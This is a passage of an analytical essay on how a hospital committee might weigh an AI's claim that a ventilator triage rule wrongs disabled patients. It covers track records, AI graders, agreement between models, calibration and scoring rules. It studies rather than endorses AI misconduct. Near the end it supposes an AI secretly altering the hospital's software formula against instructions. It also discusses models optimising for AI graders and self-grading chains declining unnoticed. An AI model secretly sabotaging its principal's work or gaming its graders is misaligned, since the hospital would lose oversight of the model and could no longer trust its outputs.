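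Before any of this, each member should write down what she thinks of the rule, how confident she is in the correction, and what would change her mind. She might write, for example, that she would reject the rule if it turned away disabled patients who were likely to survive for ten years, but not merely because it lowered their average priority. A written record avoids relying on memory, which matters because Krügel and colleagues' participants could not tell afterward what they would have thought without advice. If she later changes her mind for the reason she named, the committee has some evidence that she is applying her own standards. If she changes it for a reason she had called irrelevant, she may have learned something, but the committee should ask her why that reason matters now.

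Suppose these safeguards lowered the skilled persuader's success rate from 95% to 75% for right corrections and from 90% to 45% for wrong ones. Endorsement would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and raise the committee's credence from 0.4 to 0.53. The committee would also reject 25% of the right corrections, up from 5%.

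## Track records on questions that can be checked

Before judging the ventilator correction, the committee could check how well the AI does on questions with known answers. People often decide whom to trust this way. A hospital may ask an experienced doctor about a patient unlike any she has treated because she has usually been right about her past patients.

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, develops several versions of this idea in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay Forethought published in July 2026. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He also thinks that even if those AIs fell short, they would probably get closer to the right answers than people do.

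One of his reasons is that people already know things they can't verify, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the edge of the visible universe. A commenter on the Forethought essay replied that this belief does rest on evidence. Physicists have tested their laws on things they can observe, and the same laws imply that the distant stars continue to exist. To judge the ventilator rule this way, the committee would need a theory that makes checkable predictions and also implies that the rule does or does not wrong anyone. The commenter thinks moral knowledge grows out of experience, but did not offer such a theory.

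### Shulman's plan

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, made the proposal that Adelstein considers arguably the most promising. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs on different "epistemic constitutions", or rules of reasoning. One AI might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they conflict with those intuitions. The developers would compare the AIs on mathematics, physical science and forecasting, then put the moral questions to whichever did best.

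Suppose the AI that prefers simple theories wins the contest. It defends the ventilator rule because "save the most years of life" is simpler than a principle that makes an exception for disability. The AI that trusts intuitions about cases supports the correction, but it lost, so the hospital keeps its rule. Adelstein acknowledges that simplicity may help a forecaster because simple theories that fit old data often predict new data well, which may have no bearing on whether a rule is fair. An AI may also need to start with the right moral intuitions, which good reasoning alone would not supply.

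The contest may not test the difference that matters. Suppose the developers choose four ways of handling evidence and, for each one, train one AI that takes intuitions about fairness seriously and one that ignores them. Those intuitions make no difference to a forecast of next month's interest rates, so the two AIs with the best way of handling evidence tie for first place, even though they disagree about the ventilator rule.

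Adelstein replies that the training that makes an AI superintelligent might also give it generally accurate intuitions. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a superintelligent AI presumably wouldn't. Developers could also combine the views of several winners. If even this fails, he finds it hard to see how anyone could be assured that an AI had the right answers. A commenter at Forethought objected that people can do more than extrapolate from past successes. They can also ask whether an AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves, and adjust for known differences between forecasting and ethics. Someone replied that developers could add philosophical questions on which people are already confident. These questions might distinguish between the two winners, but people would still have to decide which of their own answers to count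 as correct.

How much the committee can learn from a good record depends heavily on whether the AI's skill carries over to moral questions. Suppose the AI correctly answers about 90% of the yes-or-no questions that people can check. If its skill carries over, it also answers about 90% of moral questions correctly, and if not, it gets only half of them right. A committee that gives the skill a 50% chance of carrying over should expect the AI to be right on 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 70% of moral questions. The AI's answer to a moral question then has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

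The table shows what this would do to a committee that gave the correction a credence of 0.25 before it heard from the AI.

| Record on checkable questions | Chance that the skill carries over | Likelihood ratio | New credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| 100% | 50% | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 6.1 | 0.67 |

A perfect record would add little to a very good one. The committee would gain much more from evidence that the skill carries over.

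### Theorems and research proposals

AI now has an excellent record in mathematics. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level mathematics, and helped solve long-open problems. If this skill carried over to questions without an answer key, models that are strong at mathematics should also be good at judging which research is worth doing.

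*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. A model is right about a pair if it prefers the same proposal as that researcher. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time.

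Leading models scored between about 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 the highest. Tossing a coin for each of 92 pairs would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 barely beat chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of how well AIs work as agents. GPT-6 Astra was not tested, so its judgment of research could be better.

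The researchers' judgments were not very consistent either, since before discussion they agreed with each other only 53% of the time, counting pairs of every confidence level. Each had only ten minutes per proposal, with 90 minutes to score all 15 and another 60 to discuss them. The models had no chance to discuss the proposals, so it is fair to say only that they did worse than confident researchers who had talked to a colleague.

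The models also failed partly because they often chose the proposal that better answered its question, although Baig and colleagues had told them not to focus on this. Fable 5 judged 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions correctly. Its overall score of 60% therefore implies that it was right on only a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, although most other models did not benefit consistently.

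Models have steadily improved at rating philosophical arguments the way experts do, but that improvement doesn't seem to carry over to the skill TASTE tests. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 led the Conceptual Reasoning Index but scored near chance on TASTE, where Fable 5 led. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so the difference between their scores on it could be luck.

The tasks also differ, since rating an argument means judging whether a given objection works, while rating a proposal means predicting what will happen and deciding how much it matters. When the safety researchers disagreed, 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% from giving different weights to importance, tractability and novelty. The ventilator correction also involves weighing, because the committee has to compare the harm to disabled patients with the years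 of life that other patients would lose. A model that is good at spotting bad arguments might still be poor at such judgments.

Models do far better when an experiment decides who is right:

- Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing they needed to reach an expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.
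- Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods to reduce failures that public benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods significantly reduced these failures, and the improvement carried over to a held-out benchmark and to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The same gap appears within single fields. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. This comparison would have penalized a model for a better idea that nobody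 pursued.

The committee should therefore trust the AI more when it claims that the life tables contain an error than when it claims that the rule is unfair. A record in mathematics or engineering is good evidence for the claim about the life tables. For the claim about fairness, these results suggest using something closer to the middle of the table than to its last row.

### Grading the next generation

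Adelstein's second route builds philosophical skill directly, without using mathematics. He thinks good philosophy is easier to recognize than to write, since many people can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good without being able to match it. Human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the philosophers agreed with the conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce AIs somewhat better than the philosophers. Those AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on.

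Adelstein sees two ways this could fail. Past some level, AIs might be unable to recognize philosophy better than their own. Their reasoning could also keep improving without moving toward the truth, because the best possible Kantian may be no better or worse than the best possible utilitarian. He doubts this second possibility, since people seem to know some substantive philosophical truths and not just how to argue well. If he is wrong, the hospital would have a serious problem, because it could end up with an AI that brilliantly defends either side of the ventilator dispute.

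In a later Forethought podcast, Fin Moorhouse was skeptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to. The result depends heavily on how accurate the graders are. Suppose each generation chooses between two possible successors, one a step better at philosophy and the other a step worse. Graders who choose correctly 77% of the time, as the researchers did on TASTE, average 7.7 steps up and 2.3 steps down over ten generations, a net gain of 5.4. With 60% accuracy the average gain is two steps, and with 40% accuracy the average loss is two steps.

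These figures assume that every generation grades equally well. Adelstein hopes that better philosophers will also be better graders, which would speed up improvement. By the same reasoning, if the generations began to get worse, the decline would also speed up. This would not show in the grades, because each generation could still receive high marks from the one before.

Graders can also make the AIs they train worse by rewarding the wrong things. Drucker and Mahowald's AI judge, for instance, was much more lenient than human experts. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) describes GPT-6.2 Astra as highly intelligent but unwise, and very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one writer's impression of one model, but a ladder would select for that ability at every step.

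Philosophers could guard against this by regrading a sample of each generation's work themselves. They would catch a fall in the early generations, when they can still follow the arguments. Moorhouse and Adelstein also discussed whether people could recognize an AI that was superhuman at philosophy, since they would have to evaluate work beyond their own competence.

### When models agree

Adelstein also proposes training several AIs separately and trusting them where they agree. He argues that they should reach the same answers if they are tracking the truth. But AIs can share mistakes, as human experts can, and many current models learned from much of the same internet text.

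In an informal test, five older models (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Grok-2) answered questions from the 2020 survey of philosophers. All five accepted that there are moral facts, that the mind is physical, and that free will is compatible with determinism, and all five would turn the trolley. Since 63% of the philosophers would turn it, five philosophers picked at random would all agree to turn it only about 10% of the time.

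The models might agree because they are right or because they share an influence, and their answers to Newcomb's problem suggest the second. In this problem, a player can take only a closed box or also take an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the player to leave the open one. Four of the five models would take only the closed box. Among philosophers, 39% would take both boxes and 31% would take one. The models may be right about something that most philosophers have missed, or people who write about the problem online may tend to favor one box.

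The models disagreed on some moral questions. GPT-4o would push the man off the footbridge, while Claude, Gemini and Grok would not. GPT-4o favored a vegan diet and Claude a vegetarian one, while Gemini and Grok accepted eating meat. If the models also disagree about the ventilator rule, Adelstein's test would give the committee no answer.

The answer that models agree on can also depend on the prompt. In another informal trial, mostly in late 2025, several models received long prompts asking them to reason impartially about what matters, and they generally answered that consciousness, suffering and wellbeing do. The short question "Does anything matter?" tended to produce nihilistic or existentialist answers. One of the models had much weaker safety training than the others and would explain how to build a bomb, yet it gave much the same moral answers. Safety training therefore probably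 doesn't fully explain the agreement, but the models may still have learned the answers from similar texts.

The committee would learn more from AIs trained on different sources. It could consult one trained mostly on the literature in favor of life-years and another trained mostly on the writings of disabled people. If both came to accept the correction, a shared source would be a less likely explanation for their agreement.

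The committee could also measure how often the models are wrong when they agree on questions with known answers. Suppose five models agree on 200 difficult medical questions, and 30 of the shared answers turn out to be wrong. The committee would then know that the models are wrong about 15% of the time when they agree on such questions, and it should not expect them to do better on ethics. Using different models does seem to help, as it did on Carro and colleagues' mixed panels.

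### Testing a method on the past

In 1800, slavery was legal in Britain's colonies and much of the United States, and many educated people defended it. Today almost everyone agrees that it was wrong, so researchers can use the case to test a method of moral reasoning. They can give the method the beliefs and arguments of 1800 and check whether it favors abolition.

The answer key is still a proxy, because it records what people came to believe. Carlsmith's point about moral convergence applies here. If opinion changed partly because of wars, economic interests or fashion, a method may predict the change without being good at ethics. But few people seriously doubt that slavery was wrong, so there is strong reason to doubt a method that would have defended it.

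A fair test must also include reforms that people now regret. In the early twentieth century, many educated reformers saw the forced sterilization of disabled people as progress, and in 1927 the United States Supreme Court upheld it. A method that favored every proposed reform would get abolition right and sterilization wrong. Suppose researchers collect 20 old proposals, ten that nearly everyone now accepts and ten that nearly everyone now rejects. A method that endorses all 20 has a likelihood ratio of 1. A method that endorses eight of the accepted proposals and four of the rejected ones has a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2.

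Around 1785, the philosopher Jeremy Bentham used utilitarian reasoning to argue against punishing sex between men, a view far ahead of its time. In the 1790s he also proposed privately run workhouses where the poor would labor under constant inspection. A defender of utilitarianism who mentioned only the first of these would make the method look better than it was.

An even closer precedent for the hospital is a Seattle committee that chose which patients would receive scarce kidney dialysis in the early 1960s, partly based on their jobs, church attendance and value to the community. Many people later condemned these criteria. The ventilator committee could ask whether someone using the AI's way of reasoning would have objected to them at the time.

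A historical test can't just ask a modern model to correct an old view, because the model's training data includes later criticism of that view. *ProgressGym* (2024), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, is an attempt to build historical tests for AI. It provides texts from nine centuries and 18 language models adapted to different periods, and one of its tasks is to predict how values will change next. However, Qiu and colleagues made the historical models by training modern ones further on old texts, so the models may retain information about later events, such as the abolition of slavery.

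Newer projects avoid this leak by training models from scratch on texts written before a certain date. One version of Ranke-4B, for example, stops at 1913. Slavery had been abolished in the United States for almost half a century by then, but people were still arguing about sterilization. Researchers could therefore test whether different methods of reasoning lead such a model to oppose sterilization. Even if a method is sound, a small model trained on limited text might fail because it reasons badly. It would also learn mostly from people who could publish, who included few of those facing sterilization.

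A method that passed would have been shown to work only on questions where opinion eventually settled, and those may be the questions on which one side had much better arguments all along. The committee cannot tell in advance whether people in 2200 will agree about ventilators as firmly as people now agree about slavery, or will still be divided.

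## Whether calibrated confidence means anything on contested questions

The AI told the committee it was "80% sure" that the ventilator rule wrongs disabled patients. For questions with answers people can look up, they can judge whether to trust such a number by checking the AI's calibration, which is the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right. A well-calibrated AI is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. It is less clear what the number measures on a contested moral question.

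### Ten claims at 80%

Suppose the AI makes ten medical claims, each with 80% confidence, and the hospital looks up the answers. If eight are true, the AI's confidence matched its record. The Brier score gives each claim a penalty of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A true claim costs (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and a false one costs (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the average is

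(8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16

If only five claims are true, the average is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. If an AI is 80% sure of a claim and says so, its expected penalty is 0.16. The expected penalty rises to 0.20 if it says 100% (0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) or 60%.

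Calibration alone does not make an AI informative. If eight of ten claims are true, an AI that assigns 80% to every claim is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the true claims from the false ones. An AI that assigns 100% to the true claims and 0% to the false ones is also perfectly calibrated, and it gets a perfect score of 0. Ten claims are also too few for a reliable test, since a perfectly calibrated AI that is 80% confident in each claim would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.

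Even on questions with known answers, many models are poorly calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) computed Brier scores for 15 leading models. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated random guesser would have. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were too confident on average, especially on hard tasks, but not confident enough on the easiest ones.

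Suppose the AI makes ten moral corrections, each with 80% confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the usual measures need only two inputs for each answer: a confidence score and a judgment of whether the answer was correct. Here the second input is missing. The penalty for each correction is 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. Nobody can say which corrections are right, so the average penalty could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, and waiting will not narrow that range.

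The confidence an AI states on a contested question could be a degree of belief in a moral fact, a willingness to bet at certain odds, a forecast of what people will come to think, or a figure based on the AI's track record on other questions. What counts as miscalibration depends on which it is.

### Belief in a moral fact

If moral realists are right, an AI can be 80% sure of a moral claim in the same way that a historian can be 80% sure what Julius Caesar ate on his last morning. Even if no record of the meal survives, there is a fact about what he ate, if anything, and the historian can be right or wrong about it. Similarly, if only 55% of the moral claims the AI is 80% sure of are true, the AI is miscalibrated, even if nobody ever finds out.

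People can sometimes detect overconfidence without an answer key. Suppose two AIs answer 100 yes-or-no moral questions and disagree on all of them, each with 80% confidence. Exactly one AI is right about each question, so their average accuracy is only 50%. At least one of them must be overconfident, although their disagreement doesn't show which. Similarly, the philosophers in the 2020 survey would be overconfident as a group if each were 80% sure of a favorite moral theory. But this method misses any mistake that everyone shares.

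### An attitude to bets

On a second reading, the number gives the odds at which the AI would bet, as in Ramsey's argument. Nobody can settle a bet on whether the rule is unjust, but a choice between two ways of preventing a wrong can also measure the AI's confidence. Suppose the AI can either stop the ventilator rule or press a button that might stop an equally grave wrong that nobody disputes, such as a hospital turning patients away because of their race. If the AI prefers the button when it has a 90% chance of working, prefers to stop the rule when that chance is 70%, and is indifferent at 80%, it is treating the rule as 80% likely to be unjust.

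Like the consistency checks, this reading requires the AI's numbers to fit together but not to be right. It may not even require the AI to give the same number in every conversation. *Revealed Rationality* recommends giving the model one role for each set of questions, because it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles. An AI might say 95% when asked to answer as a disability advocate and 40% when asked to answer as a health economist. To find out what the AI itself thinks, the committee would have to ask it without assigning either role.

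Another argument for coherence uses Brier penalties instead of bets. The table compares the incoherent pair of probabilities from the consistency checks, 0.80 that the rule is unjust and 0.35 that it is not, with a pair that adds up to one.

| Probabilities that the rule is unjust and that it is not | Total penalty if it is unjust | Total penalty if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.35 | 0.163 | 1.063 |
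| 0.725 and 0.275 | 0.151 | 1.051 |

The coherent pair does better whether or not the rule is unjust, so the AI can see that it should change its numbers without knowing which is the case.

If "80% sure" only describes how the AI would bet, the number can't be miscalibrated in the ordinary sense, because there is no record of outcomes to compare it with. The AI can still be incoherent or fail to act on the number. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal that a single verbal report is not enough to show that a model believes something. Their conditions include coherence and use, meaning that the belief should affect what the model does. An AI fails the use condition if it calls the rule 80% likely to be unjust but treats the injustice as a remote possibility when it helps another hospital write the same rule.

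### Whether expressivists can be 80% sure

If calling the rule unjust expresses disapproval of it, as expressivists think, some feature of the disapproval has to correspond to the 80%. In 2002 the philosopher Michael Smith argued that expressivists have too few features to work with. A moral judgment varies in certainty, importance and stability. For example, a committee member might be certain that it is slightly rude to keep a family waiting, but only 20% sure that the rule is a grave injustice. Her confidence can also be more or less stable when she learns something new. Smith argued that desires vary only in strength and stability, so if strength represents importance, no feature is left to represent certainty.

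Andrew Sepielli answered in 2012 with an idea from Mark Schroeder, that thinking an act wrong means being for blaming people who do it. Sepielli proposed that certainty is how strongly someone is for blaming and importance is how much blame they are for, which gives expressivists the two scales they need. On this account, the committee member is strongly for blaming rude staff a little and weakly for blaming the people who wrote the rule a lot. A critic could reply that being lukewarm about blaming someone is different from being unsure whether they deserve it.

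Expressivists must find an attitude that comes in degrees and explain why those degrees should obey the laws of probability. Julia Staffel argued in 2019 that the explanation is the harder part. The comparison of Brier penalties assumes that the rule either is or is not unjust, and measures how far the AI's numbers are from the truth. Staffel examined whether expressivists can build their own versions of this argument and of the betting argument.

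Simon Blackburn's account of moral error suggests another way to interpret an AI's stated confidence in a moral claim. On his view, roughly, people who worry that a moral opinion of theirs is mistaken are worrying that they would give it up if their outlook improved. An AI that is 80% sure that an act is wrong might then expect its disapproval to survive most improvements to its outlook. But which changes count as improvements is itself a moral question. And if calling a moral claim true only repeats it with emphasis, a committee that says half of the AI's corrections are false is disagreeing with the AI about morality, not measuring its calibration from a neutral position.

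### A forecast of what people will conclude

The committee can avoid some of these problems by asking the AI to predict something observable. The AI might give an 80% chance that most of an expert panel will accept the correction after discussion, a 55% chance that the committee will accept it after a month of reflection, and a 90% chance that most people in 2200 will accept it. These numbers can differ without being inconsistent, so the committee should ask which one the AI had in mind.

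Forecasts of whether panels will agree with the AI are the easiest to score. If the AI gives each of ten panels an 80% chance of agreeing with it and only five do, its Brier score is 0.34, the same as for the medical claims. Forecasts about the committee are harder to interpret because the AI can improve its score by persuading the members. Forecasts about 2200 can't be scored in time to help anyone now, but researchers can test similar forecasts on past changes of opinion.

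Even a perfect forecaster of panels may know little about justice. Suppose the AI correctly gives the panel an 80% chance of accepting the correction, and the panel is right 60% of the time whichever way it votes. The chance that the correction is right is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

The AI would be perfectly calibrated about the vote, but the committee would be badly misled if it took the 80% as the probability that the rule is unjust.

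### Reciprocal scoring

Some methods score people's answers without waiting for an outcome. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) divides skilled forecasters into separate groups and rewards each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median. Suppose the members of one group give probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 that the ventilator rule is unjust, so their median is 0.6. A member of the other group who said 0.65 gets a penalty of 0.0025, and one who said 0.9 gets 0.09. If each group expects the other to work hard and find the best available answer, its members have a reason to do the same.

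But people can also give matching answers without doing any work. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win a prize only if they all give the same answer. Each answer is stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to change. Now suppose Anna always does the serious work, the others know someone will, and everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. Then 500 million is the only stable answer. But it is doubtful that people should expect serious work to lead to the same answer on the ventilator rule, since ethicists who have worked on such questions for years still disagree.

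Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers could later be checked. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast quantities such as temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases a few weeks ahead. Some could win prizes for accuracy, judged by Brier scoring. Others could win prizes under reciprocal scoring for matching the forecasts of a panel of "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardized measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 with Brier scoring, −0.52 with reciprocal scoring and −0.34 in the control group. Brier scoring did slightly better on a second measure that used the whole range of each forecast.

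These results show that people can forecast well when they are rewarded for matching good forecasters. But the superforecasters had already proved accurate on real outcomes, and in this study they were competing for prizes that also depended on real outcomes. Nobody can choose a panel of ethicists by checking their past answers against real outcomes.

In August 2020, Karger and colleagues also had two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters predict each other's estimates of how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. Despite this agreement, their forecasts of total deaths were much too low. Their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021, but about 379,000 people died in 2020 and about 317,000 in the first nine months of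 2021. Later studies supported some of the teams' policy rankings but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

Reciprocal scoring can reward people for predicting a shared error. Suppose an ethicist thinks the rule is only 30% likely to be unjust, but knows the other panel's members will all say 70% because they learned from the same textbook. She expects a penalty of 0.16 if she reports 30% and zero if she reports 70%. After the tournament on COVID-19 policies, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though they estimated the difference at only 15% on average.

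AIs would be especially likely to reward each other's mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Choosing models from different companies may not solve this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that the errors of AI judges from different companies were about as correlated as those of judges from the same company.

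### Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, which he published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. Each answer then earns

log (actual share of people who gave it / share that people predicted)

Respondents score well if their answer is more common than the group predicted. They also earn points for accurately predicting what share of the group will give each answer. Prelec proved that if the group is large, its members start from the same background beliefs, and everyone else is honest, then honesty gives the best expected score.

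Suppose researchers ask whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% of people say yes, but the group predicted that 75% would. "No" gets 35% instead of the expected 25%, so its score is log(0.35/0.25) = 0.34, using natural logarithms. The score for "yes" is log(0.65/0.75) = −0.14. "No" is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg. People who know this also know that many others will say yes, while people who think the capital is Philadelphia see less reason to expect disagreement. The group therefore underestimates how many people will say no.

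*Surprising Popularity*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that the people running such a method never need to learn the truth, so they could use it on almost any topic, including the morality of abortion. The committee could ask 100 ethicists whether the ventilator rule is unjust and what share of the group will say yes. If they predict 25% but 40% say yes, the answer "unjust" scores log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and the method favors the AI's correction.

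The case for trusting the surprising answer is much weaker here. In the Pennsylvania example, the minority knows a fact that the majority has missed. More ethicists than expected might oppose the rule because they have noticed something important, or because a popular book has recently misled them. If 40% of people privately think that disabled patients' lives are worth less, but the group predicts that only 25% do, that prejudice also scores 0.47. Anyone who correctly predicts how common it is earns points for that too. The truth serum gives people a reason to report what they think, which is useful in a survey on a sensitive subject, but people can honestly report a mistake they share.

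### Confidence earned on other questions

The AI's developers might defend its 80% confidence about the ventilator rule by pointing to the AI's record. Suppose that on thousands of questions people can check, the AI has been right about 80% of the time when it said 80%. This defense requires less than Shulman's plan does, because the AI's skill does not have to carry over to ethics, only its ability to judge how reliable it is. An AI that is right about only 55% of moral questions is still well calibrated if it reports 55% confidence in its answers.

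Calibration can partly carry over from one kind of question to another. For example, training a small model to make forecasts also improved its calibration on other kinds of benchmarks. But according to *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026), a confidence threshold set under one prompt may not hold under another, even when the subject stays the same. If the AI is overconfident on hard questions, as many models are, its average record on easier ones will also make it look more reliable about ethics than it is.

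Equal confidence may not mean the same thing on moral and factual questions. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) looked at answers that models had initially given with more than 90% confidence. Models gave way to strong nudges from an authority or a majority 41.2% of the time on moral questions and 19.3% of the time on factual ones. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078). If it is real, models' moral confidence is less stable than their factual confidence. Smith's argument treats stability as separate from how confident someone is.

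The record should also come from cases in which the AI contradicted someone well informed. Suppose the AI makes 100 claims at 80% confidence about yes-or-no questions, and 80 are true. Its principal is right 70% of the time, independently of the AI. They are both right on 56 questions and both wrong on 6, while the AI alone is right on 24 and the principal alone on 14. When they disagree, the AI is right in only 24 of 38 cases, or 63%, even though it was perfectly calibrated over all 100. An AI that had taken the principal's opinion into account would not have this problem. The committee should therefore ask whether the AI said 80% before or after it learned that most members disagreed.

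### Confidence in practice

However we interpret an AI's stated confidence, it would be hard to use if it changed with every conversation. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) tested seven models on claims whose truth is uncertain, such as a claim about the average IQ of left-handed people. They started with 517 claims and wrote a denial, a narrower version and a broader version of each. They tested GPT-4o on 100 claims. In 59% of cases, the probabilities it gave a claim and its denial added up to less than 90% or more than 110%. It gave the narrower claim a lower probability only 66% of the time. Asking it to reason step by step hardly helped. The claims were empirical, not moral, and all seven models are now old.

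Later work suggests that the errors are common but often small. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' probabilities for related claims were almost never exactly coherent, but modest changes were usually enough to make them coherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats coherence as a precondition for interpreting a model's outputs as beliefs, and tests it within one chat and across separate chats.

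*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) is the largest of these tests on moral questions, covering ten recent models and 20 dilemmas in 1.35 million trials. When the models rated how acceptable each option was, their ratings were fairly similar across equivalent wordings, with a spread of 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Yes-or-no answers were much less stable. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the answer word and the order of the options together produced a bias of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the usual test, but neutral labels such as A and B revealed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. When models stated a decision in their own words, it largely matched their ratings.

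Huang also measured how sharply each model turns a slight preference into a verdict. If wording has no effect, the chance of choosing an option is

1 / (1 + e^(−θ/s))

where θ is the model's preference for that option on the scale from −1 to 1, and a small s means that the model is very decisive. Estimates of s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. A model with a slight preference of 0.1 would choose the same option 97% of the time if s is 0.03, but only 53% of the time if s is 0.95. A committee that asked the AI the same question 100 times and counted its answers would therefore learn little about how sure it was. The ratings don't measure certainty alone either. A model that rates the ventilator rule slightly unacceptable may be sure that it is a minor wrong or unsure whether it is a grave one, which is the distinction Smith says expressivists cannot draw.

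The same problem affects evidence that newer models have become more certain about ethics. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested 22 models on ambiguous dilemmas. Newer models from most companies generally chose to break a moral rule less than a quarter of the time, while models from a few years earlier often did so about half the time. The newer models may be more confident that people should follow the rules, or they may just turn slight preferences into firmer choices. Adding a detail, such as that the people in danger were family, typically made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule.

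The format of a request can affect a model's verdict more than the wording of the dilemma does. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* varied the format, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, and found that only 35.7% of verdicts stayed the same across three formats. One format gave the model no fixed list of verdicts, which probably accounts for some of the changes.

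Models also tend to sound decided where people hesitate. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared people and models on dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney, a choice much like the committee's. Although the task allowed it, the models almost never said they were undecided, while people did so across most of the scenarios. Anthropic says it wants Claude to show nuance in decisions involving moral uncertainty and disagreement, and a model that is never undecided would be poor at this. Asking a model to rate its certainty does not fix the problem. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) collected 31 answers to dilemmas from one small model. Every answer included a numerical certainty rating, even though at least seven made no definite choice.

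The committee could ask the AI for its probability in 20 separate conversations, varying the wording and format. If the answers ranged from 0.55 to 0.90, the "80%" in the original reply would depend partly on how the committee asked. The committee should also ask the AI how likely the expert panel is to accept the correction, because it can score that answer once the panel has voted.

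## How sure an AI should be before contradicting its principal

Whether 80% confidence is enough depends on what the AI does next, because a mistaken objection would harm the hospital much less than mistaken sabotage. Doctors face a similar problem when they are unsure whether a patient has a disease. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out how probable the disease must be before a doctor should treat it.

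### The threshold

Suppose a justified contradiction gains B and a mistaken one costs C, compared with going along with the instruction. If the AI's credence in its correction is p, its expected gain from contradicting is

pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when

p > C / (B + C)

If a mistaken contradiction does as much harm as a justified one does good, the AI should be more than 50% sure before contradicting its principal. If it does three times as much harm, the AI should be more than 75% sure.

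In the ventilator case, the AI could object but still draft the rule, object and decline to draft it, or go further and act against the instruction, for example by secretly changing the formula in the hospital's software. The figures in the table are illustrative. For the second and third acts, they include only what each act adds to the milder one before it.

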